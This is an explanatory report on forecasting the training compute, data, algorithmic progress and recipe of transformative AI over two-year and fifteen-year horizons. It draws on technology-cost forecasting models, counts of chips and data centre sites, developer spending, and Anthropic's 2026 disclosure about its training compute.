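# Forecasting the compute, data, algorithms and training recipe of transformative AI over near and distant horizons

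## What has to be forecast, and for which horizon

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most forecasts of it concern when it will arrive. Others concern how much computation and electricity it would take to train, and what chips, data and methods would be used. Companies and governments already act on guesses about these requirements. Companies order chips and power years before a training run starts, and some governments write rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. How accurate these guesses can be may depend a great deal on whether the system is two years away or fifteen.

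### The target and the two horizons

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI system could meet in any of three ways. It could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or it could be something like surveillance or autonomous weapons that are advanced enough to drive the transition directly.

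Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, because readers tended to imagine a smaller change than the term was meant to describe. In these charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than anything around the Black Death or the two world wars.

The definition of transformative AI does not specify a design. An automated scientist and a system that replaces most paid work might need different data and very different amounts of compute. The definition also concerns AI's effect on the world, which may come years after the training run, so the relevant date for forecasting compute, data, algorithms and training recipe is when the system is trained.

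The near horizon covers about one to four years ahead, which runs to 2030 counting from the end of 2026. Developers have mostly ordered the chips, started work on the sites and learned the methods for this period. The distant horizon starts ten years out, beyond any existing construction plan or research programme. The years between are a gradual transition from one to the other.

It is safer to state horizons in years than to call them "short" or "long", because the meanings of those words have changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord repeats the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" meant ten to twenty years before ChatGPT, which is roughly what many people with long timelines expect now. A single forecaster's uncertainty can also span both horizons. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He quotes the forecaster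 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050.

### How developers make a frontier model

Five things need forecasting. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. Power is the electricity that the chips and their cooling draw. Data is the text, code, images and practice tasks the model learns from. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At 3x a year, next year's developers match this year's model with a third of the operations. The training recipe is the main steps and methods, including the architecture, the stages of training and the type of data. A forecast of the recipe is harder to score than the other four because it can't be expressed as a number.

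Even today's recipe is only partly public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders know little about how companies develop most of their advanced models. Open projects disclose more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the data, code and training logs for six models, the largest of which competes with other strong open models.

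In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. The K2 Team did this over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature for its flagship model. Much of that text was synthetic, generated by data pipelines. Pretraining took most of the compute. A shorter middle stage continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and lengthened the passages the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

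In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks instead of predicting existing text. The K2 Team gave the model a search engine, a software sandbox or a simulated user to work with. A verifier scored each outcome, and the training software adjusted the parameters to favour successful attempts. The team trained five specialists this way, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model, and finished by training it on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and training on demonstrations took 8.6 days.

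The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning is unsettled. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger, so this trend is only suggestive. It fits the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A compute forecast that covers only pretraining may therefore leave out a growing part of the total.

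### Two identities

The first identity breaks down the compute behind a model:

**Effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Multiplying spending by operations per dollar gives the training compute. Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency then gives the compute a developer would have needed for the same result with the methods of a reference year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (about 2023) used a price of roughly 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that price, which is old but adequate for illustration, $100 million buys 4 × 10^25 operations. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reported that the new model's architecture and training methods scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. With the newer methods, the same $100 million buys the equivalent of about 10^26 operations with Kimi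 K2's methods.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending doubled in a year, operations per dollar rose by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow by a factor of 8.4. (These rates are only for illustration.)

The second identity links compute to data:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model's prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, and for these N counts only the active ones.

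With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best split is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Chinchilla, which they trained to test this, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a model four times its size that had used a similar amount of compute. Under this rule parameters and data grow in proportion, so data needs grow at half the rate of compute, as Epoch AI points out. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

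Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, to three of the K2 Team's models, and to the model that Moonshot AI's Kimi Team described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Pretraining tokens (trillion) | 6ND (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 |
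| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 480 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (sparse) | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (not sparse) | 32.2 | 21.9 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 36B (sparse) | 4.7 | 21.9 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 4,700 |

Developers go so far past 20 tokens per parameter mainly to save money. The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training, but a smaller model is also cheaper each time someone uses it. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute behind the K2 Team's flagship would have trained a model of about 134 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens. The team used nearly six times as many tokens. Part of the gap depends on which parameters are counted, since Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models and the flagship is sparse. Counting all its parameters, the flagship saw about 40 tokens per parameter. Forecasting data therefore requires a forecast of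 the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as of compute.

The table also shows that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. The 32-billion-parameter model took about twice the pretraining compute of the 375-billion-parameter flagship. The table also allows a fairly clean comparison of algorithmic efficiency. The sparse 36B model matched the 32B model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, after training on the same data with about a seventh of the compute. But sparse designs date back to 2017, so this gain does not represent a single year's progress.

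Both identities depend on the training recipe. The formula 6ND covers training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate its own attempts, which takes additional operations that 6ND does not count. A system that learned in a very different way might need another formula.

### The frontier in a given year, and transformative AI in that year

A forecast about "AI in 2029" can mean either of two things. A frontier forecast describes the most advanced AI of 2029, whatever its capabilities. A conditional forecast describes what transformative AI will look like *if* it arrives in 2029. We can check the frontier forecast in 2030, for example by counting chips. But conditional forecasts can be tested only if transformative AI arrives in the year they specify, so when people make one for each successive year, most will never be tested.

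A forecast of what transformative AI would look like if it arrived in a given year is different from a forecast of that year's frontier models. Someone can say that transformative AI in 2029 would be a pretrained model with a lot of reinforcement learning without predicting that it will arrive in 2029. And a good forecast of the 2029 frontier does not describe transformative AI if the frontier is still well short of it.

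The two forecasts differ because arrival is evidence about what the system required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run so far used 10^27 operations and did not produce transformative AI. A forecaster thinks the true requirement, at present efficiency, is equally likely to fall in any of the nine orders of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^36. Over the next two years, the largest feasible run grows to 10^29. If transformative AI arrives within those two years and efficiency has not changed, the requirement must lie between 10^27 and 10^29, which narrows the range from a factor of a billion to a factor of a hundred. Assuming arrival does not change the forecaster's estimate of whether the system will arrive within two years, and on these numbers the chance is still only two in nine.

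This selection effect applies to more than compute. A system that arrives in two years must run on chips that factories can already make, at sites that already have power or soon will, and learn from data that exists or that developers can produce quickly. That rules out designs that need a new kind of chip or ten years of robot recordings, and designs that learn so slowly from their data that no available cluster could finish training them. For the training recipe, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that, on short timelines, superintelligence is "especially likely to emerge from the current paradigm". Nearcasting, the practice of planning for transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's, relies on the same idea.

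This reasoning is less useful for forecasting a system that arrives in fifteen years. The system must still fit within the hardware of its day, but we can only guess what the hardware of 2041 will be. The range of possible requirements is also very wide, and the biological anchors report, a forecast from 2020, spread its estimates over many orders of magnitude. Methods also have more time to change. Ord expects the main technologies of 2028 to resemble today's but thinks those of 2035 could well differ, since transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. The same nine years could also suggest that methods persist, because the K2 Team's models of late 2026 are still transformers.

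A serious objection is that if transformative AI arrives sooner than most people expected, the cause may be something they did not foresee. The toy calculation held efficiency fixed, and an early arrival would put that assumption in doubt. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the current recipe produces transformative AI within two years on the available compute, and another 3% chance that an unforeseen breakthrough does it instead. If it does arrive in that time, the odds are about three to one that it came from the current recipe. For a sceptic who gives the current recipe only 1% and the breakthrough the same 3%, the odds are three to one in favour of the breakthrough. So the people who think near arrival least likely have the most reason to expect an unfamiliar recipe if it happens, and how much the selection effect helps depends on how plausible the current recipe looked beforehand.

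Software is probably the most likely source of surprise. Forethought expects that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the acceleration that follows will come largely from software and bring rapid gains in capability. If transformative AI arrives within two years, Ord would bet that some laboratory recklessly set off recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building better AI systems. Power stations and chip factories would still take time to build, so forecasts of hardware and power might remain fairly accurate. But algorithmic progress could depart from its trend within months, and the training recipe might change too.

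The claim to test is that the nearer transformative AI is, the better we can predict its compute, power, data, algorithms and training recipe. Epoch AI made a related claim, that performance on the most important general measures would be relatively predictable, at least over short time horizons. The claim about ingredients could hold for some and fail for others. For it to hold, near forecasts must have smaller errors than distant ones, and transformative AI that arrives early must do so in a way that doesn't invalidate the near forecasts.

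## How forecast error grows with the horizon

A fifteen-year forecast should be worse than a two-year one, but AI's record is too short for a good estimate of how much worse. The best evidence comes from technologies that people have measured for decades, such as transistors, solar panels and bulk chemicals.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by a steady amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

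y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n

A constant drift in logarithms means exponential improvement, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes. The shocks are independent from year to year, with mean zero and variance K², so K is the typical size of one year's departure from the trend. Farmer and Lafond built the model for falling costs, but the same arithmetic applies to a growing quantity such as training compute.

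The more traditional method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and extend it. The forecast returns to the line after a bad year, so the shock is assumed to be temporary. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so shocks are permanent and accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. The forecast for t years ahead is today's value plus t times the estimated rate. Part of its error comes from the shocks still to come. There are t of them, and the variances of independent shocks add, which gives tK². The rest comes from having the rate wrong. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the rate by t multiplies its variance by t², which gives t²K²/m. Past shocks caused the error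 in the rate and future shocks are independent of them, so the total is the sum:

**error variance = K²(t + t²/m)**

The forecast error from accumulated shocks grows with the square root of the horizon t. The error from misestimating the growth rate grows in proportion to t, and becomes the larger of the two once t exceeds m, the number of years of data. In a fifteen-year forecast based on ten years of data, the misestimated growth rate therefore contributes more error than the shocks.

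Suppose m is 10 and K is 0.2 in powers of ten, so that a typical year ends a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, above or below the trend.

- At two years, the variance is 0.04 × (2 + 4/10) = 0.096. The standard deviation is 0.31, a factor of about 2.
- At fifteen years, the variance is 0.04 × (15 + 225/10) = 1.5. The standard deviation is 1.22, a factor of about 17.

If the central forecast for fifteen years ahead were 10^30 operations, the range within one standard deviation would run from about 6 × 10^28 to 1.7 × 10^31, and roughly a third of outcomes would fall outside it.

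These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same ten yearly changes, the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7, which raises the factors to about 2.2 and 24.

The shocks in real data also tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting each year carry over a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, which changes the formula to:

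**error variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ]**

When θ is zero, this is the original formula. Setting θ to 0.63, the value that best matched their data, makes a modest correction at two years and a large one at fifteen. In the worked example, again assuming K is known, the factors are about 2.4 at two years and 43 at fifteen.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means using only the data available in a past year to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From each possible starting year, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years.

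They then divided each error by the estimated K for that technology and by the growth that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the results should follow the same bell-shaped distribution for every technology and horizon. With θ at 0.63 they did, within the deviations expected by chance. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, though it still got their pattern of growth with the horizon about right. Errors also shrank as the length of the history, m, rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

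This is good evidence for the shape of the error curve, with some reservations. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and the test rejected that value, so 0.63 may be compensating for other ways the data depart from the model. They also selected the 53 technologies using the full records, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, is among the 13 they excluded.

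There is also less evidence at long horizons. Judging by the record lengths Farmer and Lafond list, only 14 of the 53 series are long enough for any forecast fifteen years ahead. Of the 175 forecasts at that distance, 59 are for the cost of American milk and 35 are for transistors and DRAM memory chips, the only computing hardware with long enough records. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally left the overall results much the same, but equal weighting doesn't make up for the shortage of long records of fast-moving technologies.

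*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, reached a result that looks more reassuring. It hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six formulas, dropped one that forecast badly, and compared the other five on 37,745 errors. The five included Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. For all five, the square root of the logarithmic error began at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year, which means a typical forecast missed by about 12% at two years and by a factor of two at fifteen.

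The error is a factor of two here but 17 in the worked example because most of the technologies in these databases improve slowly and steadily. Nagy and colleagues found that the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so the choice of technology matters far more than the choice of formula. Solar modules are an intermediate case. Farmer and Lafond, who had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, estimated K at 0.15 in natural logarithms, or about 0.065 in powers of ten. From 2013, they forecast the 2030 price to within a factor of about three at one standard deviation, and gave only a 5% chance that it would be higher than in 2013.

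*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveys the decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. One paper from that work, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested Wright's law in a similar way and found that the law's errors usually had the same sign as those of Moore's law and were similar in size. Neither law is therefore an independent check on the other's forecasts.

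### What the model leaves out

In the model, each technology has a single underlying rate, but rates sometimes change permanently. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal-fired power stations, which became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. By contrast, Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long spans, which would make Moore's law a fair approximation only over short ones. Farmer and Lafond did not model such changes in rate, but their data contain several, so the measured errors already reflect changes of the usual size and frequency, though not an unusually large one, as might happen if AI took over AI research.

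Progress can also be more uneven from year to year than the model assumes. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked the best available values of electronic component specifications such as memory speed. For the 29 capabilities they examined most closely, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks that were extreme more often than under a normal distribution and found that these mainly increase errors at short horizons, because shocks average out over many years. A two-year forecast may therefore miss badly more often than the formula implies.

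A random walk has no upper limit either. If spending on the largest training run started at $1 billion and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $930 trillion after fifteen years, several times the annual output of the world economy. The formula would put a wide band around that figure and assign the upper half as much probability as the lower half.

Forecasters who expect a ceiling usually fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted one family of S-curves to the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and with only 5% of the eventual spread completed. This is more encouraging than the random walk's record at the same horizon, but it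 concerns the adoption of technologies that ran their full course, and performance may behave differently. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) also shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

People can also influence many of these quantities, which makes the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matter more than their similar past accuracy suggests. The two laws performed alike because production grew exponentially in almost every case, so time and cumulative production rose together. Suppose cumulative production grows at 25% a year and cost falls at 10%. If cumulative production grew at 50% instead, Wright's law would predict that cost falls at about 17% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. The historical data can't settle which is right, because they contain too few cases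 where production growth changed. Training compute depends more on decisions than most quantities in these databases do, since a few companies choose how much to spend and a government could limit the size of training runs. Past averages are of little use for forecasting what happens after such a decision.

### Why the records in AI make the rate so uncertain

The t²/m term matters for AI because the available records are short. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, which gives about 16 yearly changes. In 2025 the evaluator METR introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and its tests of older models extend the series back to 2019. Benchmarks often provide even shorter records. Scores on MMLU, a broad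 test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the expert level of about 90%. The test therefore gave only four yearly changes before it had little room to show further progress.

The table keeps K at 0.2 in powers of ten and varies only the length of the record.

| Past yearly changes (m) | Error factor at 2 years | Error factor at 15 years | Share of 15-year variance from the mis-estimated rate |
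|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 49 | 79% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 24 | 68% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 17 | 60% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 12 | 48% |
| 40 | 1.9 | 8 | 27% |
| Rate known exactly | 1.9 | 6 | 0% |

The length of the record makes almost no difference to a two-year forecast, but in a fifteen-year forecast, having four yearly changes to work from instead of 40 multiplies the error factor by six. Forecasts based on the two ends of the review's range, fourfold and sixfold growth a year, also move further apart over time. The faster rate gives 2.25 times as much compute as the slower one after two years and about 440 times as much after fifteen.

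Measuring more often does not improve the estimate of drift, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. A hundred models released over two years can give a better estimate of K, but they still provide only a two-year record for estimating the growth rate. Discarding old data because the field has changed makes m smaller still. Rates measured over different periods can also differ greatly. A standard estimate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 is about 3x a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year from models of 2023 to 2025, though the gap is partly because it measures something different.

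K may also be larger than 0.2. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest were the most erratic. They fitted two curves to this relationship, which give a K of about 0.28 and 0.47, in powers of ten, for a quantity that changes fourfold a year. Both figures are extrapolations, since the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year. Even with the lower K and a trend estimated from 16 yearly changes, the error factor is about 2.6 at two years and 32 at fifteen.

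All these factors apply to a forecaster who knows only the past values of the series. Farmer and Lafond expected that adding other information, such as production or research spending, would improve on their method. But when M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty measures of the surrounding product market to the past record of 204 component capabilities, their forecasts got no better. Chip orders and construction schedules are more promising, because they bear directly on what companies will be able to run in the next few years. They can reduce the error from shocks in a two-year forecast, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty about the growth rate, which dominates the error in a fifteen-year forecast.

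## Forecasting training compute from chips, spending and schedules

Developers order chips and start building sites years in advance, so forecasters can estimate near-term training compute by counting hardware instead of extrapolating past trends. This method is much better at estimating how large a training run could be than how large a run any company will choose to do.

### Counting chips

The forecaster starts by adding up the chips that manufacturers have sold and the sites that companies are building. For sites, Epoch AI estimates electrical capacity from satellite images, permits and public statements, then converts it to computing capacity using the energy efficiency of the chips each owner mostly buys. A few owners simply announce how many chips they have. The forecaster then works out which company will use each site, and what share of that company's chips will work on a single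 training run. The rest is multiplication:

**training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

In March 2026 the largest AI site Epoch AI knew of was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, the unit of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose a developer put 700,000 of them on one run for 100 days, at 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation:

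700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 operations

The speed depends on how many bits the chips use for each number. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the 8-bit speed, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit could get nearly 4.8 × 10^27 operations from the same site. Counting in H100-equivalents can also overstate how much 16-bit work newer chips can do. Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with twice as fast for older chips. Rubin chips that count as 700,000 H100-equivalents would therefore do less than half as much 16-bit work as 700,000 real H100s.

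The same calculation works for sites that don't exist yet. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. With the other assumptions unchanged, those chips could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10^28 operations by mid-2028.

### Chips, sites and spending in 2026

| Quantity | Recent level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold in total through 2025 | 2.5x since 2024 |
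| Largest single site | 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 | 3.3x since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | $50 billion planned for 2026 | 3x |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Almost $40 billion a year at the rate of late 2026 | 4x |

The growth rate of 2.5x a year for chip sales comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Epoch AI puts the rate at roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth shows some signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips reached customers. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022. That estimate covers all available chips rather than new sales, and its period includes the 2023 surge. Projecting 3.3x a year instead of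 2.5x for four years would triple the forecast capacity.

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

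Total spending has been easier to predict, at least a few weeks ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion projected in February, when the quarter was already half over.

The leading developers are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total. Epoch AI expects both companies' computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026.

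OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can increase their compute faster than the world total only by using a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the three companies together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share is 25%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip within about three years. So their current growth rates may hold for most of the near horizon, but can't be projected much beyond it unless chip production grows faster.

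For the largest single site, construction schedules and the growth trend give different forecasts. Extending the 3.3x trend gives a record of nearly 3 million H100-equivalents in July 2027. But Epoch AI reviewed the sites that could plausibly set a record and concluded that none will be much larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, until the second half of 2027. It then expects two much larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, to bring the record back to the trend around the start of 2028. The trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, a fivefold difference after two years. Its estimates for the individual record sites are much more precise. It expects them to be within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and three months on opening date four times out of five, but warns that planned sites are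 less certain and more likely to slip than to open early.

### Who will use the chips

Total computing capacity is easier to forecast than how much of it each developer uses. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that one decision about which of these chips to count as a developer's own could change that developer's total by 10–25%. The uncertainty is greater for developers inside large technology companies. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

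A data center's user can also change. xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 and trained its Grok 3 model there, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. It lists no user for QTS Cedar Rapids, which is due to hold 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. A forecaster can be fairly sure that someone will have that capacity without knowing whether anyone will use it to train a frontier model.

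Even when the assignment is correct, it is uncertain how much compute will go to one training run. A large site may serve customers and run experiments at the same time. A developer could also link several sites for one run, though this is uncommon today.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that year that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. Training compute had grown enormously from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, and OpenAI's supply of chips was still growing fast, so extrapolating from either would have predicted a larger run for GPT-5.

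Most of GPT-4.5's training compute went into a very large pretraining run. By the time OpenAI was preparing GPT-5, reinforcement learning was giving larger gains than pretraining for the same compute. Applying much more of it to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken time, experiments and practice tasks that OpenAI did not have while rivals were releasing new models. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI instead put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model, which was also cheaper to serve, and so GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected this drop to be temporary because developers would scale up reinforcement learning until it also needed very large runs.

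Scores that Anthropic published in December 2026 fit this explanation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss (error in predicting unseen text) than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the test settings differed. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

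### Anthropic's disclosure

Alongside those scores, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave a more direct test of outside estimates by disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN, a clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

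In the worked example above, the chips at New Carlisle would perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Anthropic presumably trained some of its 2026 models in 2025, when the site was smaller, but even in June 2025 the site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^27 operations in 100 days. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would use its largest site for one long run would have overestimated the compute for most of the 2026 models by at least a factor of ten.

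Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving its models. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and utilisation is 40%, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations. That $4.1 billion would then have bought about 3 × 10^27 operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million, roughly a thirtieth of the budget. The rest would cover experiments, other models and runs that led to no release. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if most of it goes to research rather than the final run.

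Nesov's revision of his estimate shows how reasonable assumptions can produce such a large error. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND, that gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of about four because the number of parameters enters the formula twice, as N and as a factor in D.

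The disclosure covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so a few others could be much larger. Nesov thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations. He expects Anthropic to begin pretraining a larger model in January 2027, and now guesses it will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, down from his earlier guess of 6 × 10^27.

The chip count is therefore best read as an upper limit on a run's compute. Suppose a forecaster knows a site's capacity and utilisation each to within a factor of 1.3, the length of the run to within 1.5, and the share of the site's chips that the run will use to within 5. If these errors are independent, the forecast would be accurate to within a factor of about 5.5. Knowing everything except the share perfectly would only reduce that to 5, so better satellite images would add little, while disclosures by developers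 could help a lot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Laws that use a compute threshold

Some laws apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

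By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 are below the Californian threshold, although some were among the world's most capable when released. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it has trained even one larger model, but California's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. Many of these models are probably above the European threshold, although Kaplan gave no lower bound on their compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, so the European rule depends less on a good compute forecast.

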